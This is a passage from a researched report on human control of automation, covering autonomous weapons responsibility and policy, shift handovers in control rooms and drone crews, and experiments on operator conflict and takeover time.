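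The Patriot cases fit this argument poorly. The software followed rules that people had written, and engineers could have predicted that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder might match them. Many people each controlled part of the outcome, and few of them could see the other parts, but nobody had lost control in Matthias's sense.

Some scholars dispute that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) argues that commanders share responsibility because they decide where a weapon operates and under what limits. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare weapons with other engineered products. They argue that a regulator can set a tolerable failure rate, and that anyone who ignores it is to blame. If everyone met a reasonable standard and a rare failure still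 killed someone, there might be nobody to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses.

This is a good reply to the claim that responsibility disappears, and the RAF board's list of contributory factors suggests whom one might question. The reply is less reassuring in practice, because when a programmer, a trainer, a route planner and a general each hold a small share of the responsibility, each can blame the others.

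In *Moral Crumple Zones*, M. C. Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control. The reprimand recommended for the Patriot director fits this description well, but the Tornado crew's case does not, since the US inquiry cleared them. Elish's idea cannot settle whether a particular operator deserves blame, which depends on what the operator knew, what the display showed and how much time was left.

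### From human control to human command

Many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" of weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes "meaningful human command" instead. They argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to choose the means.

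The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado supports part of their argument. The most important decisions came before the Patriot crew had its minute to decide whether to fire. They concerned the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the flight routes, which are all command's responsibility. A standard that examined only the crew's decision to fire would have missed them.

But mission command also relies on a subordinate who understands what the leader means. The Patriot director intended to prepare, and a human crew in semi-automatic mode would have had a chance to understand that, but the software acted only on the launcher's status. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Until machines can interpret intent reliably, a commander needs a direct way to stop them.

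### Measuring the human share

Requiring a person's approval does not show that the person influences the result. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation telling the UN that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) offer a way to measure the operator's influence in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*. In a simple case with one machine output, their measure is

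responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the outcome, *Y* is the machine's output and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(*Z*) is how uncertain an observer is about the outcome beforehand. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty remains, on average, once the observer knows the machine's output. If the output settles what will happen, the human share is zero.

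Suppose software labels 100 of 1,000 tracks as hostile, and a crew fires at 90 of those and none of the others. The overall chance of firing is 9 per cent, so the uncertainty about whether the crew fires at a track is 0.436 bits. Once the label is known, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits for each track labelled hostile and zero for the other 900. A tenth of the tracks are labelled hostile, so the average across all tracks is 0.047 bits. The crew's share is 0.047 ÷ 0.436, or about 11 per cent.

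| Hostile-labelled tracks the crew fires at | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0% |
| 90 of 100 | 11% |
| 50 of 100 | 35% |

Douer and Meyer found that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can leave people with less responsibility than it implies. In later laboratory experiments, their predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility participants actually took and how responsible they felt.

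However, the score measures causal influence, so a high score doesn't indicate good judgement. A crew that tossed a coin over each hostile label would score about 35 per cent, while a crew that carefully checked all 100 labels and correctly agreed with every one would score zero. An assessor would therefore need to consider the crew's accuracy as well. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it could show that Patriot crews rarely overruled the software, but not how to divide responsibility for shooting down the Tornado.

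### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). As CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell in early September 2026, so a newer text may have replaced the version described here.

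The 2023 text requires an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The interface must also clearly show the system's status and which actions are performed by the operator and which by the system. A Patriot display that met this standard in 2003 would have shown the director that a ready launcher would fire by itself.

The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A homing drone that has lost its link can only end the engagement. The department's provision on deactivation sets no deadline for stopping a function and does not specify who in the chain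 of command should be able to do so.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects rather than people. Much of Patriot's use fits that description. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are also exempt, which would cover many homing drones. Exempt weapons must still meet the interface requirements.

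According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. US senator Ruben Gallego worries about the speed of the update, and in a letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026) he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. CSIS argues for broadening the definition of a weapon system so that software that combines sensor data and selects targets counts as one in its own right. Reviewers would then have to examine the classification stage, where the Tornado engagement began to go wrong.

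### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and through a group of governmental experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its current mandate is to draft elements of an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group had not agreed on a text by the start of 2026.

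In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, adopted a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. The vote was 166 to three, with 15 abstentions. Such a resolution cannot by itself bind any state.

Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States preferred "judgment" because "control" might imply constant human input, and the new phrase accommodates that preference. It does not specify how much judgement a given context requires. Two governments could accept the phrase and still disagree about whether the Tornado's attackers could exercise enough judgement with one minute, a software label and an unanswered query to go on.

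## Field studies of shift handovers in control rooms and drone crews

Accident reports cover only the handovers that ended badly. Most handovers go well or go wrong without doing harm, and researchers who sit in control rooms can watch these, including the ones in which the relieving operator catches a mistake. The best-documented studies come from civil settings, but a relieving drone crew also has the difficulty of taking over a task that it did not see develop.

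### What a relieving crew has to be told

A relieving pilot can read altitude, speed and fuel from the screen, but the screen seldom shows why the aircraft is where it is or what the outgoing crew planned to do next. The entries in this table are invented.

| Kind of information | What the display shows | What the outgoing crew has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The aircraft is circling at 12,000 feet | It is waiting for a convoy due in 20 minutes |
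| Pending action | The altitude it is cleared to fly | A controller has promised a lower altitude and will call back |
| Abnormal setting | No alarms | The crew silenced one alarm because its sensor is faulty |
| The automation's next step | The current mode and route | At the next waypoint the aircraft will turn for home |

A handover briefing can concentrate on what the displays leave out or get wrong. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. Outgoing dispatchers did not normally say where the ambulances were, because a map showed that. They did mention ambulances that the map showed in the wrong place and problems it did not cover, such as a broken stretcher.

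Crews easily forget instructions they have given the automation for later, because these have no effect until something triggers them. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a drone pilot whose crew began a flight with a valid lost-link plan and never updated it. If the link had failed later in the flight, the aircraft would have flown into terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The error was found at the handover to the next crew.

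On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from the pipework of a pump that was out of service and covered the opening with a temporary plate. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, tried to start the first one. Gas condensate leaked and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry blamed the night shift's ignorance on poor communication at the shift handover and on failures in the permit system for maintenance work. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* cites Piper Alpha alongside a flooded basement at a Bulgarian nuclear plant, where an incomplete handover was also an important cause.

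### Twenty-one strategies in four control rooms

Patterson and colleagues searched the notes from four earlier observational studies for 21 handover strategies, which they took from previous work on mission control and from comparisons with hospitals. Observers had spent 67 hours in NASA's space shuttle mission control, 177 in two Canadian nuclear power plants, 60 in a US railway dispatch centre and 118 in the Toronto ambulance centre. Briefings lasted from one to five minutes for the ambulance dispatchers and up to 15 minutes in the nuclear plants.

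| Strategy | Where staff used it |
|---|---|
| Brief face to face, with questions | All four |
| Get a further update from someone other than the person being relieved | Mission control, ambulance |
| Limit interruptions | All but ambulance |
| Let the incoming person raise topics too | All four |
| Put off new actions until the briefing ends | All four |
| Give the outgoing team's view of possible changes of plan | Mission control |
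| Read information back | None |
| Write a summary beforehand | Mission control |
| Have the incoming person check the current status | All four |
| Cover topics in the same order every time | None |
| Have the incoming person read recent log entries | All four |
| Review automatically recorded changes | Reported when needed, but not observed |
| Keep on-call staff up to date | Mission control |
| Have the briefing given by whoever worked the last shift | All four, except for ambulance breaks |
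| Give the incoming person first access to tools and current data | All four |
| Pass on paperwork with handwritten notes | All four |
| Make the moment of transfer unmistakable | All four |
| Let others see at a glance who is responsible | All four |
| Overhear colleagues' briefings | Mission control, ambulance |
| Have the outgoing person watch the incoming one work | Mission control, rarely elsewhere |
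| Delay the transfer during a critical activity | All four |

Mission control staff passed on intentions most deliberately. One outgoing controller believed that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry, although the decision at the time was to leave it on. The incoming controller could then argue the case if the question came up again. Of the 75 questions that incoming controllers asked in 16 handovers, eight were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" A handover can therefore correct a mistake as well as cause one, but an accident database contains only handovers that caused mistakes.

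Staff showed who was in charge mainly through objects, with the incoming person taking the chair or plugging in a headset. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in before the outgoing colleague had handed over. Drone crews on different continents share no chair or headset, so they need a spoken statement or a display to show who has control.

The absence of read-back is surprising, since pilots and air traffic controllers routinely repeat instructions to each other over the radio. Patterson and colleagues did not measure whether any strategy worked, so the absence does not show that read-back is useless, and a strategy that all four control rooms use could be essential or merely customary. The original observers had also been studying other things and may have missed some strategies.

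### Errors after a change of air traffic controller

Air traffic controllers relieve each other several times a day, and US authorities record their "operational errors", in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) cites an analysis of errors from 1997 to 2000. Nine per cent occurred within five minutes of a controller taking over a position, 18 per cent within ten and 35 per cent within twenty.

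Whether such figures are evidence that handovers are dangerous, as many people in air traffic control believe, depends on how long controllers stay at a position. Their contract generally limited a stint to two hours. If every stint lasted that long, the first 20 minutes would make up 17 per cent of working time, and 35 per cent of errors would be about twice the expected share. If every stint lasted one hour, the first 20 minutes would make up 33 per cent of working time, and the share of errors would be close to what was expected. Schroeder and colleagues had no figure for the average stint.

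The errors are also spread evenly over those 20 minutes, with 9 per cent in the first five, 9 per cent in the next five and 17 per cent in the last ten. If controllers were most at risk while still working out the traffic, the first five minutes should have a higher share of the errors. This isn't conclusive either, because two aircraft that the outgoing controller forgot to mention may not meet for 15 minutes.

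Investigators of air traffic control errors have seldom blamed the handover briefing. They cited it in at most about 1 per cent of errors in 1979 and 1980, and in 12 per cent in a 2003 report. In *Position Transfers in en Route Air Traffic Control*, Bailey and Scarborough (2007) examined 455 errors that investigators had linked to a faulty change of controller. They note that even a complete briefing fails if the outgoing controller has misunderstood the traffic.

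More recent European figures suggest that handovers are a minor but persistent factor. Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, found that a handover played a part in 9 of 97 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route in 2024. In six of the nine, a controller overlooked a nearby aircraft when clearing another to move. Controllers failed to resolve the conflict in time in six of the nine, about the same proportion as in the whole sample, so conflicts involving handovers were no harder to stop than the rest.

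*Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007) describes how researchers from NATS, the UK air traffic company, observed and filmed controllers in London in 1999. A handover took 25 seconds on average. Controllers thought they needed about two minutes afterwards to understand the traffic fully, but the video showed that most senior controllers took more than three, so interviews alone would have underestimated the time.

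NATS then introduced a checklist called PRAWNS, for pressure, runways, airports or adjacent sectors, weather, non-standard information, and strips, the paper slips that controllers matched to aircraft on the radar. In a four-month trial from October 2000, handovers lengthened to 45 seconds, incoming controllers asked more questions, and outgoing controllers passed on fewer incomplete plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, but this finding is weaker than the changes in behaviour because four months is too short to rule out chance. The controllers had also been briefed on good practice and knew that researchers were watching them, so the checklist may not account for all of the changes.

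Controllers also have to use the checklists they are given. In a Canadian case that Fassert and Bezzina describe, a controller who needed an immediate break gave a colleague a short briefing and left the room without mentioning that two aircraft were in conflict. Each position had a checklist, but neither controller was in the habit of using it. In a Portuguese case, a controller with only two aircraft to hand over chatted about football with the colleague taking over. The two aircraft lost separation within seconds of the handover. The incoming controller had asked no questions, perhaps because the outgoing one was a former instructor.

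Later advice covers staffing around the handover as well as the wording of the briefing. *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions*, a 2004 safety message from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, asks the outgoing controller to stay available for a few minutes. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* advises against replacing both controllers on a sector at once. A drone unit could similarly relieve the pilot and the sensor operator at different times, so that someone who knows the recent history is always in the station. The US FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out the process step by step. An earlier version made both controllers responsible for the briefing and required the incoming controller to state or otherwise indicate that they had taken over.

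### The I-PASS hospital study

The largest test of a structured handover comes from medicine. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) compared error rates before and after nine North American hospitals trained their junior doctors to hand over patients in a set format called I-PASS. The name is a mnemonic for five steps, listed in MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what still has to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then sums up what they have heard. This last step is a form of read-back, and the mnemonic fixes the order of topics, two strategies that Patterson and colleagues found in none of their control rooms.

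| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. Errors fell by 23 per cent overall, with significant reductions at six of the hospitals, and preventable harm fell by 30 per cent. Spoken handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes during the same period. However, unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier or the reviewers more lenient.

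Starmer and colleagues tested the I-PASS mnemonic as part of a package that also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the programme going, so the results don't show how much the mnemonic contributed. A drone squadron that only printed the letters on a card would be using one part of what was tested. *When teamwork is not enough* stresses that tools such as I-PASS depend on teamwork and usually need coaching.

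The parts of I-PASS that deal with pending actions and contingencies should carry over best, since a drone crew needs the same information. I-PASS does not cover the equipment. Unlike a doctor taking over a patient, a drone crew can inherit lever positions or a stored minimum altitude, and it usually has less time to discover a misunderstanding. In the 2016 MQ-9 accident, the aircraft hit the ground less than three minutes after the crew took control.

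It would also be much harder to show a benefit by counting accidents. Hobbs gives a rate of 4.0 MQ-9s destroyed per 100,000 flying hours in 2015. In a hypothetical fleet that flew 300,000 hours a year, a 23 per cent reduction would mean about nine losses instead of twelve, which could easily happen by chance. Only some of those losses would be related to handovers. A study of drone crews would have to count something more frequent, such as facts missing from a briefing.

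### Changing crews during a drone sortie

A long drone flight can involve several handovers. In a hypothetical 20-hour sortie, a launch crew hands the aircraft to a mission crew, two more mission crews follow on eight-hour shifts, and the last hands it to a recovery crew, for a total of four handovers. If each handover carried an independent 2 per cent chance of losing an important fact, the chance of losing at least one would be about 8 per cent. Anthony Tvaryanas, a US Air Force researcher cited by Hobbs, makes the same point about cumulative risk. This estimate does not account for errors that a new crew catches, such as the outdated lost-link plan.

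Incident records contain little information about these handovers. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021) report a lack of data on drone incidents in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, so they asked pilots to recall hazardous events. One pilot described a ground check in which the receiving station had its power set at 80 per cent and its parking brake off. When control switched, the engine revved and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Another pilot said that several people feel responsible for a drone, and that many of them run to the control station when something needs attention. Such accounts reveal problems missing from databases, but they cannot show how common the problems are, since pilots remember dramatic events better than routine ones.

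Some handovers also leave a gap in control. Hobbs describes a "break before you make" transfer, in which the first station shuts off its command link before the second establishes one. For several seconds or longer, neither pilot can command the aircraft or talk to air traffic control through its radio. The FAA said in 2013 that it would not accept this method for future flights in civil airspace.

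Shift work also tires the crews who hand over control. A 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues, which Hobbs cites, found boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots, and identified the control station as a major source of the boredom. In surveys for the Air Force by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, crews often named long hours and shift work as sources of stress. None of these studies measured whether tired crews gave worse briefings, although that is reasonable to expect.

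Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue but add handovers. Portuguese air traffic safety staff reported a similar trade-off after they made handover training compulsory in 2000. Incidents within ten minutes of a handover fell sharply, but incidents began to occur more often at the end of a shift, probably because of fatigue and longer busy periods. A squadron that lengthened its shifts to avoid handovers might likewise replace errors at handovers with errors late in the shift.

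Guidance for drone crews is firmer about the need for a briefing than about what it should cover. Huebner, an FAA safety inspector, calls standardized turnover briefings vital on long missions, partly because a mission commander may never see the aircraft the launch crew prepared. Hobbs, of NASA's Ames Research Center, notes that recommended training for civil remote pilots covers control transfer, but lists as an open question how pilots should confirm that two stations' settings match. MQ-9 crews must follow the US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), so a rule there on comparing stored settings would carry more weight than advice.

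### Logs and summaries for the incoming crew

Software could prepare part of the briefing. Mission control already had automated logs of changes in sensor readings, but Patterson and colleagues found that these could not pick out significant changes, unusual plans or urgent priorities. They recommended using such logs to supplement a conversation, not replace it.

Hospitals have tried using language models to summarize long patient records for handovers. In a 2024 study of emergency department patients, Hartman and colleagues used a model to draft handoff notes from medical records. Clinicians rated the drafts slightly below doctors' own notes for usefulness and safety, which is a good result for a first draft. However, medical records contain a lot of written reasoning, while a drone's log mostly contains commands and positions. A model could use the log to report that the crew changed course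 at 03:10, and might also generate a reason for the change, but a wrong reason stated confidently could mislead a relieving crew more than no reason at all. Recording the crew's conversation would give the model more information if the crew had said its intentions aloud.

Finding abnormal settings doesn't require a language model, only the comparison of stored and current values that the Nevada crew lacked.

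## Experiments on conflict and unnoticed changes of control

In a laboratory, an experimenter can take control away from an operator at a chosen moment, repeat this with a dozen others, and record where each was looking, whereas field researchers have to wait for a change of control to go wrong.

### A robot that drove home

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute. The 13 participants were defence staff who had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room and used a screen to work with a real ground robot outdoors. In supervised mode, the robot drove itself between waypoints. Moving the joystick gave the participant manual control until they let go.

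The mission took about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. The participant then took over to bring the camera within 1.5 metres and read both messages. At this point an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched to supervised mode and headed for base. Three things changed on the screen:

- The battery icon turned orange, with "Low battery" below it.
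- The mode display changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice.
- The mission display changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

The participants had practised this failure once, along with three others, and had been told to let the robot go home immediately. Nine of the 13 kept steering it back to the target instead. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away and they took control again. This surprised them, but all nine said afterwards that they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes. With so few people, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 90 per cent.

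### Attentional tunnelling

Psychologists call this excessive focus attentional tunnelling. A person concentrates on one display or task and misses information elsewhere, including alarms showing that the task no longer matters. Dehais and colleagues looked for it with a head-mounted eye tracker, which recorded how long participants watched the video, how many areas of the screen they looked at and how often they shifted their gaze between those areas. They also measured each person's heart rate relative to its resting level, as a sign of stress and effort.

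| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Screen areas looked at, on average | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
| Looked at the battery display | None | All four |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict narrowed people's attention, but the data also fit the reverse order. The nine had been looking at fewer and fewer areas since they began scanning for the target, and even before the failure they spent more time on the video than the other four. They may have missed the conflict because their attention had already narrowed. The gap in heart rate also has a simpler explanation, since the nine were still driving and the four had stopped. Another group that read the target without a battery failure would have helped separate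 these possibilities.

*Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, an earlier account of the experiment by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, gives results for each of 14 participants. Ten failed to understand the conflict, though seven of them had looked at one or two of the three signals during it. The four who understood took between 6 and 35 seconds, and all had looked at the battery icon and at least one other signal. A larger icon might therefore have helped the three people who looked at none of the signals, but the other seven needed something that connected the battery to the robot's behaviour.

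### Replacing the picture with a message

Another alarm at the edge of the screen does little to help an operator who is looking only at the middle. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, in *GHOST*, had already proposed software that would reconstruct what an aircraft pilot had done, detect a conflict and send a countermeasure. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried a countermeasure on the robot operators. When the battery failed, the video disappeared for one second. For the next three seconds, a message in its place explained that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. The video then came back with the message over it for three more seconds, and the robot stood still during the whole sequence.

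All 11 participants who received the message understood what was happening, and ten let the robot go home. The eleventh thought the battery had enough charge left and carried on. In a comparison group of 12 who received no message, eight carried on. If the message had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance a little under one time in a hundred. Nine of the 11 also looked away from the video area within a second of the picture disappearing, usually to the battery or mission display.

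Other accounts give slightly different counts. Tessier and Dehais report that 9 of 11 gave control back at once, and Mercier and colleagues report 10 of 12. The difference probably comes from one participant who let go only after 26 seconds and another whom Dehais and colleagues left out because of eye-tracker problems.

More seriously, the 12 people in the comparison group appear to be the first experiment's participants with one left out, although Dehais and colleagues say that they assigned people to the two groups at random. The averages for the first experiment imply that its 13 participants looked at a total of 59 screen areas during the failure. The comparison group's total is 56, and one more persisting participant would typically have added the missing three. Mercier and colleagues also describe the work as two successive experiments. If the same people were counted twice, the eight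 who persisted do not independently confirm the original nine, and the two papers cover about 25 people instead of 36.

The experiment also cannot show which part of the countermeasure worked. Unlike the ordinary alerts, the countermeasure appeared in the middle of the screen, explained the robot's behaviour in words, hid the task and stopped the robot. A message laid over the live video might have worked as well without hiding anything.

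### Autopilot failures in a flight simulator

Civil pilots have shown similar delays when an autopilot fails. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reports two studies run for the US aviation regulator in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers told the pilots that the research was about the routine use of autopilots, then introduced four failures during each flight. The table gives results from the second study, which had 24 pilots.

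| Failure | How it develops | Median time to first response |
|---|---|---|
| Roll motor runs to its limit | Aircraft rolls at 12–15° a second | 3.1 seconds |
| Trim motor runs nose-down | Autopilot hides the effect at first | 6.1 seconds |
| Pitch sensor fails | Nose drifts at 0.2° a second | 12.5 seconds |
| Attitude indicator drifts | Autopilot banks to follow the false reading | 34.8 seconds, to a first diagnosis |

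Certification tests at the time allowed a pilot in cruise about one second to notice an obvious failure and three more to act. Most pilots responded that quickly only when the roll motor failed. Slow failures usually leave more time to recover, but one pilot took more than four minutes to begin diagnosing the false attitude reading.

The trim failure was by far the most dangerous. Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover, and the experimenters froze the simulator as the aircraft approached the ground or exceeded its speed limit. The trim motor pushed the nose down while the autopilot's elevator motor pushed it up, so the aircraft seemed to be flying normally until the elevator motor could no longer compensate. If the pilot then pressed the disconnect button, the elevator motor stopped and nothing opposed the trim. To stop the trim motor, the pilot had to keep the button pressed or pull a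 circuit breaker. As at Nagoya, the pilot took over an aircraft that was already out of trim, but here two parts of the automation had been working against each other.

A warning tone made no detectable difference to recovery. Half the pilots heard one with the trim failure, and seven of them failed to recover, compared with six of those who had only a warning light. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the first study, two of the 29 pilots reported never hearing the tone, possibly because its high pitch was in the range that people lose with age and noise exposure.

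Some pilots noticed a failure but kept the autopilot on. When it rolled the aircraft too far in the first study, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected it straight away, after about six seconds on average. Ten others flew against it first and took about 26 seconds to disconnect it. Beringer and Harris give reasons other than ignorance for keeping it on: some organizations prefer pilots to work with an autopilot through a mild fault, and an owner may want to observe the symptoms for the repair technician.

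### Making a conflict felt

Designers can also use force feedback, in which a motor pushes the stick or wheel in the direction the automation is steering. An operator who steers the other way feels the resistance without looking at a display. In *Haptic shared control* (2012), David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer review experiments on this approach, many with car drivers, and report faster and more accurate control, less effort and less need for visual attention. However, they found little evidence about long-term use, including whether people come to rely on the feedback too much.

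Those benefits come mostly from normal operation, in which the person and the automation roughly agree. In a conflict, the operator also has to work out where the force is coming from. Beringer and Harris retell the story of a pilot whose aircraft pitched down while the autopilot was on. The pilot and passenger both pulled back, and the nose went down further. They found the cause only when the pilot saw the trim wheel turning. On Aeroflot 593, the co-pilot could have mistaken a change in force for the boy's hands on the other wheel. With force feedback, the ISAE participants would probably have noticed that something was steering against them, but not that the battery was low. Over a satellite link, the force would also arrive late.

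### When the software can switch too

The ISAE participants did not know that the robot had changed its plan, but Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, studied a system that announced every change of control. Their robot could run under manual or autonomous control, and in "mixed-initiative" trials either the operator or the software could switch modes. The software switched when the robot made poor progress towards its goal. Each announcement combined an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, a synthetic voice naming the new mode and a notice on the screen.

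| Who could switch | Simulated robot: time | Simulated robot: switches | Real robot: time | Real robot: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (manual only) | Not compared | Not compared | 366 s | None |
| Operator only | 419 s | 10.4 | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Software only | 392 s | 3.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Either | 374 s | 13.6 (1.3 by software) | 350 s | 15.1 (3.4 by software) |

In the simulation, 16 people finished faster and reported less workload when the software could also switch. But they had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier on the same course, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building and rotated the order of the trials among 12 people. This time operator-only switching was clearly faster than manual control, while the mixed system did not differ reliably from either.

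Chiou and colleagues name a "conflict for control" between the operator and the software as one of two major challenges for such systems. The number of switches is consistent with such a conflict. With the real robot, the mixed system produced six more switches per run than operator-only switching. The software made 3.4 switches per run, so the operators must have made about 2.6 more than when only they could switch, perhaps to undo the software's switches. Runs with more switches by the software also tended to be slower, although the software may have switched more often because a run was already going badly.

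Better alerts would do little to resolve this kind of conflict, because the operator knows about the switch and disagrees with it. The remedy is either to make the software better at detecting when an operator has slowed down on purpose or to limit its authority to switch.

### False alarms

The replacement message was the only alert in these experiments that clearly changed what people did. The experimenters sent it at the moment of the failure, whereas a system in service would have to determine when to interrupt. They therefore did not measure how often the message would be a false alarm.

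One option is to detect tunnelling in the operator. Tessier and Dehais describe rules that combine gaze and heart rate into an alert level, and show the results for two participants. The level rose to high for both during manual steering. It stayed high for the participant who never understood the conflict. For the one who did, it had risen before anything went wrong and dropped only after the conflict ended. Careful steering looks much like tunnelling, so the system could easily interrupt someone who is doing the job properly.

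Suppose such a detector checks an operator once a minute and raises a false alert in 5 per cent of ordinary minutes. If a real conflict occurs once in 20 hours of steering, the operator would lose the video about 60 times unnecessarily for each real conflict. The ISAE robot could safely stand still during the message, but a drone landing at 35 metres a second would travel 140 metres in the four seconds without video. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommend the method only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk.

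A simpler trigger would be the conflict itself. The robot's software recorded that it was returning to base and could detect joystick movement. An alert based on those two facts would need no eye tracker and would stay off during normal steering. It would still be wrong when the battery sensor was faulty, and it would annoy an operator who had knowingly decided to stay, as one of the 11 did. Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight-simulator study in which 2 of 13 pilots, after a similar countermeasure, continued a landing they knew was dangerous.

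### Differences between the laboratory and service

Some features of these experiments probably made the failures easier to handle than they would be in service. The ISAE participants had practised the low-battery procedure shortly beforehand. Beringer and Harris's pilots met a failure roughly every 15 minutes, so after the first they had reason to expect more. A drone crew might meet its first real failure after hundreds of uneventful hours, late in a night shift.

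Other features made them harder. Pilots in a fixed simulator could not feel a sudden roll that they would have noticed at once in the air. The robot operators worked alone, without a colleague who might have seen the orange icon. They were also new to the machine, whereas regular users of automation form their own ideas about its quirks, as Perry and Ammari found in interviews with 16 drivers of semi-automated cars (*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, 2026). Such ideas can help an operator recognise a problem or lead them to explain it away.

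The stakes in the experiments also differ from those in military operations. An ISAE participant who ignored the battery risked stranding a robot on an outdoor test ground, and may have assumed that the experimenters wanted the task finished. A military operator might have stronger reasons both to stay on a target, such as a patrol waiting for the answer, and to leave it. The experiments cannot show which reasons would prevail, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often military crews would persist.

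## Experiments and models on when to hand control over

The robot operators in the French experiment lost control while they were steering the camera towards a message they had to read. The same change of plan would have interrupted very little shortly before, when the robot was driving itself and they were only watching. The safety of a transfer depends on what the receiver is doing at the time and how soon the vehicle needs a decision. Most of the evidence comes from civil research on automated cars, whose drivers have to take the wheel when the automation reaches its limits.

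### Takeover time

Takeover time is the interval between a request to take control, or the event that makes it necessary, and the person's first deliberate action. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, measured it in a motion simulator. Participants did a visual task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 kilometres an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon told them to take over. Some participants got this request five seconds before they would reach the crash, and others got it seven seconds before. A comparison group met the same crash while driving by hand.

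| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration after driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

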